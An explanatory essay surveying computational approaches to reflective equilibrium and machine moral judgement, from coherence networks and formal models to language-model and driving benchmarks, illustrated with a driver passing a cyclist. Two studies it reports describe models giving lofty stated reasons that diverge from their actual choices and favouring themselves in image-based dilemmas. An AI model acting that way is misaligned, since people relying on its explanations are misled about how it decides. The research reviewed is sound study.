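Critics have often accused coherence theories of circular reasoning, since each belief is supported by others that depend on it. Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that a network evaluates all its elements at the same time rather than in a chain. This explains how mutual support can be calculated, but it doesn't help with the driver who wants to frighten cyclists, whose beliefs also support each other.

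Their reply about truth is more promising. They agree that truth means matching the world, and that coherence alone doesn't ensure this. In science, however, their programs favour the results of observation and experiment, though these can still be rejected. Since the world partly causes these results, a theory that coheres with them has some connection to the world.

Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that this is harder to extend to ethics, because it isn't obvious what would count as an observation. Evidence can count against the driver's factual beliefs. A study might show, for instance, that frightened cyclists ride less predictably and don't stay off the road. But if he thinks cyclists' fear doesn't matter, a report that the pass terrified someone counts against his view only if the network also includes a principle against frightening people.

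In ethics, considered judgements usually take the place of observations. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to regard it as credible, so reflective equilibrium could produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath took this further with the example of someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random. If that person held the view calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, it would be a considered judgement by Rawls's test.

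T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, emphasises that people have to examine such judgements by looking for principles that would explain them, facing the arguments against those principles, and working out what else the principles imply. The driver would have to say whether others may frighten him whenever they think he doesn't belong somewhere. Most people would give something up at this point. A person who didn't could still end up with monstrous views in equilibrium, and Carl Knight compares him to a scientist who clings to creationism while apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison is partly fair, because no method works for people who refuse to let it change their minds. But a scientist's colleagues can point to fossils, and it is still unclear what the equivalent would be in ethics.

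Different people may also reach different equilibria. Scanlon doesn't think this makes the method useless, because two people who disagree can go back over their starting judgements and later revisions and ask where one of them made a worse decision. He also says that someone can accept that another person has followed the method conscientiously without accepting that the resulting principles are justified. So even a leading defender of reflective equilibrium doesn't claim that it guarantees the truth.

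Considered judgements may be biased in ways that calm reflection doesn't remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Peter Singer argues that some moral intuitions are evolved emotional reactions to circumstances that no longer exist. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium can include these findings, so a person who learns about a bias can correct for it. Singer thinks a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is almost empty. Scanlon accepts part of the charge, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgements or principles as justified before the process starts.

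These replies work much better for people than for Thagard's network, because they depend on someone noticing an objection and changing her mind. The network can't detect that its engineers gave the cyclist's fear too little weight because they have never ridden a bicycle in traffic. Someone has to tell the engineers, who then have to change the network.

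## Other computed versions of reflective equilibrium, and how they perform

Thagard's network treats a driver's principles and her opinions about particular cases as the same kind of element, and a program works out together which ones to accept and which to reject. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) think this misses the core of reflective equilibrium. They object that earlier formal accounts, including Thagard's and the one by Yilmaz and his co-authors, define coherence but don't separate a person's commitments from the theory that systematises them. Those accounts don't represent the process in which a person tries out a principle, finds that it explains most of her opinions, and reconsiders the ones it doesn't explain. Beisbart and colleagues built a model that represents this process.

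### Commitments and a theory

The model uses a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but she needn't accept either, and her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways.

Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool of sentences. Any sentence can be a principle, a commitment or both. For example, someone can believe that drivers should never cross a solid line but not use that belief to explain her other opinions.

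Three measures score each combination of commitments and theory. In the formulas, N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- *Account* is how well the theory's implications match the commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds a penalty of 1. An implication on which the person has no opinion adds 0.3. If the penalties add up to D, account is 1 − (D/N)².
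- *Systematicity* rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. With p principles and q implied sentences (including the principles), it is 1 − ((p − 1)/q)².
- *Faithfulness* is how far the person has kept her original commitments. If she has dropped or reversed R of them, it is 1 − (R/N)². New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

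The three weights add up to 1. The program holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything, choosing at random among ties. Since Z never falls and there are finitely many combinations, the process always stops.

However, it may stop too early, because a better combination may require changing the theory and the commitments together. A combination with the highest possible Z is a *global optimum*. A global optimum is an equilibrium if its theory and commitments are consistent with each other. Beisbart and colleagues call it a *full* equilibrium if the theory also implies every commitment and nothing else.

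### A driver revises her opinions

The main example in the paper has seven sentences with logical links but no content. These invented sentences about driving have the same links:

1. Drivers may never cross a solid line.
2. Drivers may pass a slower vehicle whenever, and only when, they can see that the road ahead is clear.
3. It is wrong to cross a solid line to reach a parking space.
4. It is wrong to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist on a clear straight.
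5. It is wrong to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist on a blind bend.
6. It is fine to cross a solid line to pass a tractor on a clear straight.
7. It is wrong to pass a cyclist on a blind bend even if the line is broken.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4.

Suppose a driver starts with opinions 3 to 7 and no view on the two general principles. Her opinions are consistent, though oddly she would cross the line for a tractor but not for a cyclist. Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Their formulas give these scores.

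| Step | Change | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her theory becomes sentences 2 and 3 | 0.9705 |
| 2 | She accepts 2, rejects 1, and decides that crossing for the cyclist is fine after all | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Her theory drops 3, leaving only 2 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | She stops having an opinion on 3 | 0.9918 |

At step 3, the theory no longer explains her opinion about parking spaces, but the gain in systematicity is larger than the loss in account. At step 4, she gives up that opinion, and her opinions match the theory again. Nothing changes after that, and she has reached a full equilibrium.

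She now treats the cyclist and the tractor alike, which is an improvement. But she has also lost a reasonable opinion about parking, only because her remaining principle is about passing. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.10, and systematicity has 0.53, she keeps that opinion. The result is then an equilibrium but not a full one, since her theory doesn't explain everything she believes, yet it seems more sensible than the first result.

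The run could have ended differently, because at step 1 a theory made up of sentences 1 and 7 scores exactly as well as one made up of 2 and 3, and the program picks between them at random. If it picks 1 and 7, the driver ends up believing that nobody may ever cross a solid line, even for the tractor, and her final Z is the same. Whether she thinks a car may cross the line to pass the cyclist therefore depends on that random choice. If she starts out thinking that crossing for the tractor is wrong too, there is no tie and she always ends with "never cross".

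Like Thagard's network, this model can't produce a new principle. It can adopt sentence 2 only because someone put that sentence in the pool and decided what it implies.

### Half a million simulated cases

Beisbart and colleagues kept the links from their example and tried 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of cases the process ended at a global optimum, and three quarters of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

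Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model on a much wider range of cases. Their *Introduction* describes 200 randomly generated sets of arguments over pools of six to nine sentences and their negations. They combined each set with 20 random sets of starting commitments, 36 settings of the weights and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 cases. They followed every branch, up to a limit, where the program would have chosen at random between tied options.

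One version drops the squares from the formulas, which makes the measures linear. Another keeps the squares but lets the program change its attitude to only one sentence at each step. The last version drops the squares and also limits changes to one sentence at a time. The chapters *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, *Full RE States* and *Consistency* report how often the distinct end points had various properties.

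| Share of end points | Original | Linear | Original, small steps | Linear, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | 76% | 73% | 33% | 45% |
| Full equilibrium | 9% | 24% | 5% | 20% |
| Consistent commitments | 73% | 73% | 69% | 82% |
| Consistent commitments after an inconsistent start | 46% | 42% | 45% | 64% |

Full equilibria made up about 71% of end points in the original test with random starting commitments, but only 9% here. Different weights can't fully explain the drop, since the share was still about 57% when Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights. Their example was probably unusually tidy. Two principles cover nearly everything in it, while a random set of arguments may contain no principle that implies much. Real moral opinions may be tidier than random sentences, but nobody has shown that they are as tidy as the example.

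The consistency results are also less impressive than they first appear. Freivogel and Cacean consider them satisfactory for all four versions, and the original model rarely introduces contradictions, since 96% of its end points from consistent starts were still consistent. But more than half of its end points from inconsistent starts still contained a contradiction, and people who turn to reflective equilibrium usually want help resolving contradictions.

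The results depend heavily on the weights. In the linear versions, the process removes every contradiction if account has more weight than faithfulness, and none if it has less. Each mismatch with the theory adds a fixed penalty, as does each abandoned opinion, so the process always chooses whichever penalty is smaller. In the original version, a second departure adds a larger penalty than the first, which leads to compromises and a more gradual change.

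Critics such as Brandt have said that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. They leave open whether the method requires particular weights, the right weights vary with the topic, or people may choose their own. If people may choose, a driver who dislikes cyclists can protect his opinions by giving faithfulness a high weight, though he would have to disclose that he had done so.

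The model also raises the question of what justifies its result. In roughly a quarter of cases, the original version ends somewhere other than a global optimum. A driver who reasoned her way to such a point would have made the best available change at every step. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards judging the steps by where they lead, which would give her a reason to keep looking, while someone who thinks following the right procedure is enough would say she can stop.

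According to an earlier version of *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, the original model often revises its commitments only once before stopping, which is less back and forth than the description suggests.

Realistic cases are also too large for the program. The study's *Summary* mentions a reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem that has 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no opinion on each, so the program would have to consider 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments every time it revised them. The small-step versions avoid this search, but they reached global optima less often as the pool of sentences grew. Censi and colleagues estimate that a single American state has about 200 traffic rules, which is far larger than anything in these tests.

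### Where the starting judgements come from

Freivogel and Cacean used random starting commitments, which is fine for testing a procedure. A car maker would need to use real people's commitments and decide whose to include.

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a version of reflective equilibrium that draws on research into how people make moral decisions. They want to describe people's considered judgements, and the principles that might govern them, in computational terms, then look for coherence between the two. The results should help engineers build ethical systems and psychologists explain moral judgement. The paper sets out a research plan and does not give a single algorithm that produces an equilibrium.

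The experiments on jumping the queue, by some of the same researchers, show that the first part of the plan might produce a model that predicts people's verdicts. To complete the equilibrium, someone would have to compare those verdicts with a principle and decide which should change. A good prediction doesn't help with that decision, because a model can predict a prejudice as accurately as a considered judgement.

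Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021) address this problem in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, using the Moral Machine's data on public preferences as their example. They argue that policymakers should treat such preferences as one input, rather than following them directly or ignoring them, and look for coherence between public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles. The weighing is done by people rather than a computer, and public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

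A preference for saving more lives would do well under this method, since many moral theories support it to some degree. A preference for saving people of high social status would not do well, even if many visitors to the website shared it. Age is harder to settle because saving the young preserves more years of life, and some philosophers think it fair to favour people who have had less of their lives, but Germany's Rule 9 forbids distinguishing by age.

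Unlike a survey alone, the method gives developers a reason for using some preferences and rejecting others. It also suits the case of the cyclist and the solid line. The experts who ranked people's wishes agreed about putting the cyclist before the passenger, but they didn't agree about the line. Developers might reasonably use public opinion to help settle how much the line matters, but not to put the passenger before the cyclist.

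Someone still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and people will disagree about that too. The Moral Machine's answers are also a poor substitute for considered judgements, because they come from website visitors who may have thought for only a few seconds. Asking the same people again after they had heard the arguments would be closer to what Rawls had in mind.

### Language models that build the network

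All these methods need someone to say which claims support or contradict each other. Huntsman and Thomas tested whether language models could do this for a coherence network.

They started with a network whose links they knew and generated sentences to fit it. In one example, "the living room is hot" contradicts "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". It is consistent with "the living room is bright and the bedroom is cold", and has no link to "the kitchen is bright". A language model receives the sentences in a single prompt and has to recover the links by labelling each pair −1, 1 or 0. In harder versions, the sentences contain numbers that make a property only partly true.

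Huntsman and Thomas tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, and reported promising results for models designed to reason at length before answering. In a later paper, *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) writes that some models recover networks with few links very accurately. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

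They measured success with the micro F1 score, which pools the decisions about all the pairs. If all three labels count, the score equals the share of pairs labelled correctly, and it can overstate a model's performance when links are rare. For example, ten sentences make 45 pairs. If only nine pairs have a link, a model that labels every pair 0 scores 0.80 without finding any of them.

Even one error can change the result. In the version of the cyclist network where passing beat waiting by 18 to 17, overlooking the link that gives "do not delay others needlessly" its credibility would produce a tie.

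The benchmark is also easier than ethics because it gives two sentences a positive link if they are about the same room and don't contradict each other. In a moral network, a positive link usually means that one claim supports another, as "don't treat people unfairly" might support "don't squeeze past the cyclist". Detecting that a hot room isn't cold doesn't help a model determine whether squeezing past is unfair.

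Huntsman applied the method to real arguments, including a televised February 2025 meeting about the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o extracted claims from the transcript, and he merged and edited them into a list of 19. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, built the network five times. Huntsman matched up the five versions by hand, averaged the weights, and selected the six claims about ending the war.

A program then scored all 32 ways to divide the six claims into two groups. Each score was the sum of the weights of the links between the groups, with the sign reversed. The best division had three links of −1 and three of 0.5 between the groups, for a score of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. It put three claims in favour of diplomacy and a quick ceasefire in one group, and three about Russia's broken agreements in the other. Huntsman accepted the second group because he regarded one of its claims as an established fact.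 Giving priority to a claim in the first group instead would have reversed all six verdicts.

Huntsman's later examples rely more on the models. For the Melian Dialogue, in which the Greek historian Thucydides has Athens demand the surrender of the island of Melos, o1-mini built a 12-claim network 30 times, and Huntsman used the median weights. The best division put the Athenians' claim that hope is unreliable on the Melians' side, and he thought history showed how significant this was. But in his larger, 20-claim network of the same dialogue, a nearly identical claim about hope is on the Athenians' side. So the result can depend on how many claims the language model extracts, and there is no obvious right number.

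Huntsman also argues that ChatGPT 4 did better than an expert at judging whether claims are consistent. He had it rate pairs of claims about the *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988, and compared its ratings with a researcher's hand-made ones. In the four largest disagreements, he sided with ChatGPT. But in two of them, the researcher had recognised that the claims were consistent and given them a negative link for technical reasons. So only two of the four cases support his argument, and he judged those himself. ChatGPT also rated only pairs the researcher had already chosen to link.

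Language models can therefore replace much of the work of setting links by hand, but engineers would still have to check the links that involve a moral judgement and decide which claims deserve priority. For a car behind a cyclist, the language model would link "unfair" and "squeezing past" based on whatever it had learned about fairness.

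## Moral judgement learned from text and images

A language model learns a word like "fairness" from how people use it, without a programmed definition. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. After "he squeezed past the cyclist on a blind bend, which was", people are more likely to write "reckless" than "considerate". To predict many sentences like this, the model has to learn something about how people use "reckless".

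In a second stage, developers use human judgements directly. They may ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. Or they may collect descriptions of situations, each with a person's verdict, and train the model to reproduce the verdicts. Some developers also write principles for the model to follow, but neither method requires them.

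### Delphi, an early attempt

Delphi is the best-known early system trained on moral verdicts. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a language model that specialised in common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi returned a short verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is fine, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. It classed throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

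On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi gave the expected verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. But these examples came from the same collection as the training data. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi could at best give roughly the results of a poll of the people who supplied the judgements, so if most of them thought bicycles didn't belong on the road, a perfect Delphi would give that verdict too.

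Jiang and colleagues accepted much of this. They described Delphi's verdicts as a record of what people think and admitted that the model was inconsistent and had pervasive biases, which the public helped expose by sending it over four million queries. They also presented Delphi as only half of Rawls's method, because it captured common moral opinions but principles of justice were still needed to correct the unjust ones.

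Their claim that machines need a special moral textbook has held up less well. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar point out that general training on internet text, followed by training on instruction-following and human feedback, was enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. GPT-3 had received only the training on internet text.

### Listing what matters

Researchers now disagree about how good that reasoning is. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), one of the most ambitious tests, is meant to assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, professional philosophers wrote a weighted list of criteria that a good analysis should meet. Another language model checks each answer against the criteria one by one. Leading models scored only around 70%.

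Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written essays. So they asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics contained.

| Model | Score for its essay | Share of the philosophers' rubric in its own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
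| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers thought mattered, so they could identify more than their essays had shown. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics were too specific by MoReBench's own standard, and that rewriting these raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points.

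The results for the small models are harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model. Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. But LLaMA's lead suggests that the test is easy, because a long list of standard considerations, such as consent, honesty and the risk of harm, will match a good part of almost any philosopher's list. The essays separated strong models from weak ones much better.

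Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only the models or only the philosophers raised. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, 11 models raised 5,748 considerations that the philosophers missed, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers raised, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. GPT-5.4 helped with the counting, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, at 4.44 to 1. A different judge would have made the comparison more convincing, though this result doesn't prove bias.

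A good rubric for the cyclist's case would include his lack of protection, the solid line, the bend and the impatient driver. A model could list all four and still recommend overtaking on the bend. Zhu and Lazar recognise that a model can know the considerations without being able to organise them into a sound judgement.

### Competence or imitation

A model might also list the right considerations because it has seen thousands of similar lists. Haas and colleagues, who distinguished moral performance from moral competence, call this the *facsimile problem* and regard it as a central difficulty in testing language models. As Libert and colleagues explain it, a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

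Haas and colleagues identify two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and the relevant ones change with context. People around the world also hold different moral views, so a model that serves all of them can't be evaluated against one group's answers.

One proposal is to combine adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. For driving, an adversarial evaluation might use a case that resembles a familiar one but differs in a morally relevant way. For example, a driver might cross a solid line and stop on the wrong side of the road to shield a cyclist who has fallen off. A model that has only learned to associate crossing solid lines with recklessness will classify her action as reckless. A confirmatory evaluation might move an upcoming bend closer in small steps and check that the model becomes less likely to overtake.

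Competence matters partly for practical reasons. According to a passage quoted by the UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues think competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A car will meet situations that nobody tested, and its test results are weak evidence of how it will handle them unless it got the tested situations right for the right reasons.

### Fine words and different choices

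*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of imitation in the reasons that models give. It used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which classify people by the kind of reason they give. A driver who stays behind a cyclist to avoid a fine is at stage 1. One who stays because everybody has to obey traffic law is at stage 4, and one who appeals to a universal principle of respect for persons is at stage 6.

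One study gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who can save his wife only by stealing a drug. It used three styles of prompt, collected more than 600 responses, and had another language model assign each response to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% of the responses were at stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% of human adults. Neither the style of prompt nor the dilemma made much difference. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but even the smallest averaged above stage 5.

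Kasat and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to talk like mature moral thinkers, which they call *moral ventriloquism*. Most models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained to reason at length.

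The gap would be worrying in a car that cited a cyclist's dignity to explain its driving and then passed too close to him. But the measure is questionable, because Kohlberg designed his stages to classify reasons and thought people could defend either choice at any stage. Heinz can steal the drug out of respect for life or because he's afraid of his wife's family. The comparison with ordinary adults is also less damning than it looks. A philosophy lecturer would probably score at stages 5 and 6 on all six dilemmas, and nobody would conclude from this alone that she was only imitating moral reasoning.

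### Do models rank moral values?

A test that does not use the explanations avoids these problems. If a model rates frightening a cyclist as worse than breaking a traffic rule, and breaking a traffic rule as worse than delaying a driver, it should also rate frightening a cyclist as worse than delaying a driver. This property is called *transitivity*. Without it, no ranking of the three wrongs fits all of the model's choices.

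Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five widely used models for transitivity. They gave each model short descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. Each model compared every pair of principles 12 times, at six levels of severity and with the two options in both orders. The researchers then applied three standards of transitivity to the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

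| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The more probable choice in every pair fits one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| The same, with a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six. The choices clearly had some structure, because if coin tosses had decided all 21 pairs of the seven principles, only about one set in 400 would have met the first standard by fitting a ranking.

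However, in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or whether there was one. If the principles always appear in the same sequence, a bias towards the first option could even create a ranking. Wasson and colleagues note that people's choices can reverse in similar ways, but a reversal without a moral reason is a fault in people as well as machines.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Anyone who reported only the averages would have wrongly concluded that the models shared a stable moral outlook much like most people's.

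The main limitation is that the models had to answer immediately, without the reasoning that current models can do first. Other work has found that models allowed to elaborate sometimes reach different conclusions. A model that reasons first might be more consistent.

Libert and colleagues found instability in a more realistic setting. They put nine frontier models in charge of tasks in three simulated situations, such as monitoring a chemical plant where a leak is developing and the model has orders to wait for a legal review. They wrote five paraphrases of each situation, keeping every morally relevant fact unchanged, and raised the stakes in five steps. In the worst case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. No model was coherent in all three situations, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another.

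The model almost always acted when given one wording and almost never when given another, a difference of 99 points. Both choices were defensible in each situation, so some wavering would be unsurprising, but a difference this large means that the wording determined the choice.

### What the text gives away

In all of these tests, somebody has also already put the situation into words. Kilov and colleagues criticise researchers for relying too much on scenarios that explicitly highlight the moral features. Whoever writes "a cyclist with no protection on a blind bend" has already done most of the annotation that Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy doubted a car could do.

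Before a system can apply any principle, it has to determine which aspects of a situation matter. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the feature problem, and they found no general method for solving it. Tests can therefore check only for features that their designers thought of. They also distinguish predicting how a population would judge a case, as Delphi did, from deriving a judgement from a moral principle and the relevant features of the case. Researchers often confuse these two tasks, but a model can be good at either without being good at the other.

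Few researchers check whether a model's stated reasons support its decision, according to a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*.

### From words to pictures

A vision-language model has to find the relevant features in an image. Usually, one network converts the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the words of the question. Developers train the combination on images with matching text, most of which describes what is in the picture without saying what is morally wrong with it. *MoralCLIP* (2025) tries to address this by training a model on images and text labelled for moral concerns such as care and fairness. It notes that most earlier moral datasets contain only text.

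Good moral reasoning in text doesn't necessarily carry over to images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how models handle dilemmas in words and in pictures. With pictures, the models were less sensitive to how much good an action would do, and more likely to break moral prohibitions and favour themselves. This happened even in models that behaved well in text. A car maker therefore can't treat a language model's MoReBench score as evidence of how the model will respond to camera images.

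*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) alters pictures or their text without changing the moral situation, and concludes that vision-language models' moral judgement is fragile. Its images come from Moralise, a collection with labels for 13 moral topics, including harm, fairness and responsibility. So value labels on images already exist, though these weren't made to describe driving.

### Norms in everyday video

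*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify what a person should do next in a real situation. It uses 1,077 short first-person videos of ordinary activities, such as hiking with a partner who gets stuck in the mud. For each of 1,853 questions, a model picks the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it.

A language model wrote most of the answer options. The researchers then removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video, and two people checked each of the rest. The design required people to agree on the answers, which partly explains the high human score.

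| | Correct action and justification |
|---|---|
| Humans | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Always picking the same option | 25.3% |

In a sample of 100 questions, more than 70% of the models' mistakes came from gaps in their knowledge of norms or from giving the wrong norm priority, and fewer than a quarter came from misperceiving the video. The models did better on questions about safety and coordination than on questions about making one's intentions clear to others. All three matter on the road. For example, a driver who plans to wait behind a cyclist also has to avoid looking as if she is about to overtake.

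These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. But a pilot study in *EgoGapBench* (2026) found a weakness that a single overall score would not show. It added an option to 543 of the questions, describing an action seen either in the same video or in a random one. In two sets of results, accuracy was 57.5% and 62.6% when the action came from a random video, but fell to 42.4% and 32.4% when it came from the same video. The models often chose an action that was happening in the video instead of what the person should do. A model with this weakness might recommend overtaking the cyclist because the man behind has started to overtake.

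### Driving scenes

Tests of vision-language models on driving mostly measure skills other than moral judgement. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) tests a driving model on five public sets of questions, which concentrate on spatial judgement, locating objects, driving decisions and traffic risk. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of the newest general models steer a real Toyota Corolla round traffic cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. This test measures handling, and the course had no people on it whom a model could treat fairly or unfairly.

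*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes ethical dilemmas. GPT-4o made the utilitarian choice in 91% of them, DeepSeek-VL chose self-sacrifice in 99%, and Phi-3.5-Vision made the selfish choice every time. The smaller of two Qwen2-VL models made mostly selfish choices, while the larger made almost entirely utilitarian ones. All of these models are old now, and the results don't show whether a model's answers depended on what mattered in the scene or just reflected a tendency to pick one type of answer.

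Two studies from 2026 come much closer to the question about value labels.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected real clips of human driving that scored badly on standard rules, such as keeping to the lane, and asked people whether the driving was still reasonable in context. People judged 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second samples to be failures.

The researchers then tested whether various systems could tell the two kinds apart, using 1,083 samples with a higher share of failures. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen reasonable sample higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

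| System | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| Standard driving rules | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge (8 billion parameters) | 78.9% |

Without special training, two leading general models did little or no better than guessing. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 76.7%, the same as a system that approved of everything would have scored, because 76.7% of the samples were reasonable.

DriveJudge gets its result by dividing the work. A vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant. Ordinary programs then calculate how well the driving complied with those rules, and the score is a weighted average:

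score = Σ (relevance × weight × compliance) / Σ (relevance × weight)

Suppose a car crosses the line to pass a cyclist on a clear, straight road. With four equally weighted rules, it might score 1 for safety, progress and comfort and 0 for lane keeping, for an average of 0.75. If the model excludes lane keeping as irrelevant here, the score becomes 1. On the blind bend, it should keep the rule in the average. Kant thought no further rule could settle when a rule applies. DriveJudge learned to judge this from examples of what people found reasonable.

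This result is evidence against the claim that a machine can't sort driving by human judgement. A fairly small model learned a distinction that people had made but not defined, well enough to beat the written rules by 21 points. The model also received a map of the lanes and the objects around the car, which made the task easier. It still got about one comparison in five wrong.

But "reasonable" is only partly a value label. Sun and colleagues sort failures into lane keeping, traffic rules, progress, comfort and safety margin. A driver could pass a cyclist legally, smoothly and at a safe distance, yet still intimidate him into riding in the gutter, and this fits none of those categories very well. An annotator might still call the pass unreasonable, but DriveJudge could represent that judgement only through one of its seven rules.

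The second study, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), builds on the interviews with 18 experts and uses almost exactly the case of the cyclist and the solid line. The researchers showed versions of GPT-4.1 a simulated view of a cyclist ahead on a road with double solid lines, and asked whether the car should overtake or stay behind. In one condition, they also gave the model the 13 kinds of reasons from the interviews and told it to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest. They took overtaking as the reference answer because most of the experts had recommended it.

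Giving the model the reasons significantly changed its decisions and brought them closer to the experts', whereas a model that only made up explanations afterwards would have decided the same way with or without the reasons. The effect was uneven, however, and the model responded to some changes in the situation more than others.

The study provides less evidence about whether the model could see what mattered. The prompt supplied the speeds, the distances, how long the car had been following, whether another vehicle was behind, and the moral considerations. The scenes with and without a driver behind the car used the same image, so the model learned about that driver only from the text. The researchers also chose the model and prompt style that agreed best with the experts in the basic scene, so the agreement there is partly a result of that choice.

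Reading another driver's intentions from a picture may be even harder. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of the field, treats interpreting cues to those intentions as an open problem. It notes that flashing headlights can mean "go ahead" in one driving culture and "get out of my way" in another.

### What a direct test would need

No published test appears to require a vision-language model to apply value labels such as "unfair to the cyclist" to real driving clips. Existing studies suggest what such a test would need to include.

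The test would use real recordings, without descriptions that give away the answer. The model would first answer an open question, such as "what matters here?", and then choose labels, because seeing the labels first would reveal what to look for. Annotators would follow the same steps, and each clip would stop before its outcome.

Some clips would come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the vehicle behind is an ambulance. Editing a real recording this precisely is difficult, so researchers might have to supplement the recordings with staged scenes or good simulations. They would also reword the questions and reorder the options, since models can be very sensitive to both.

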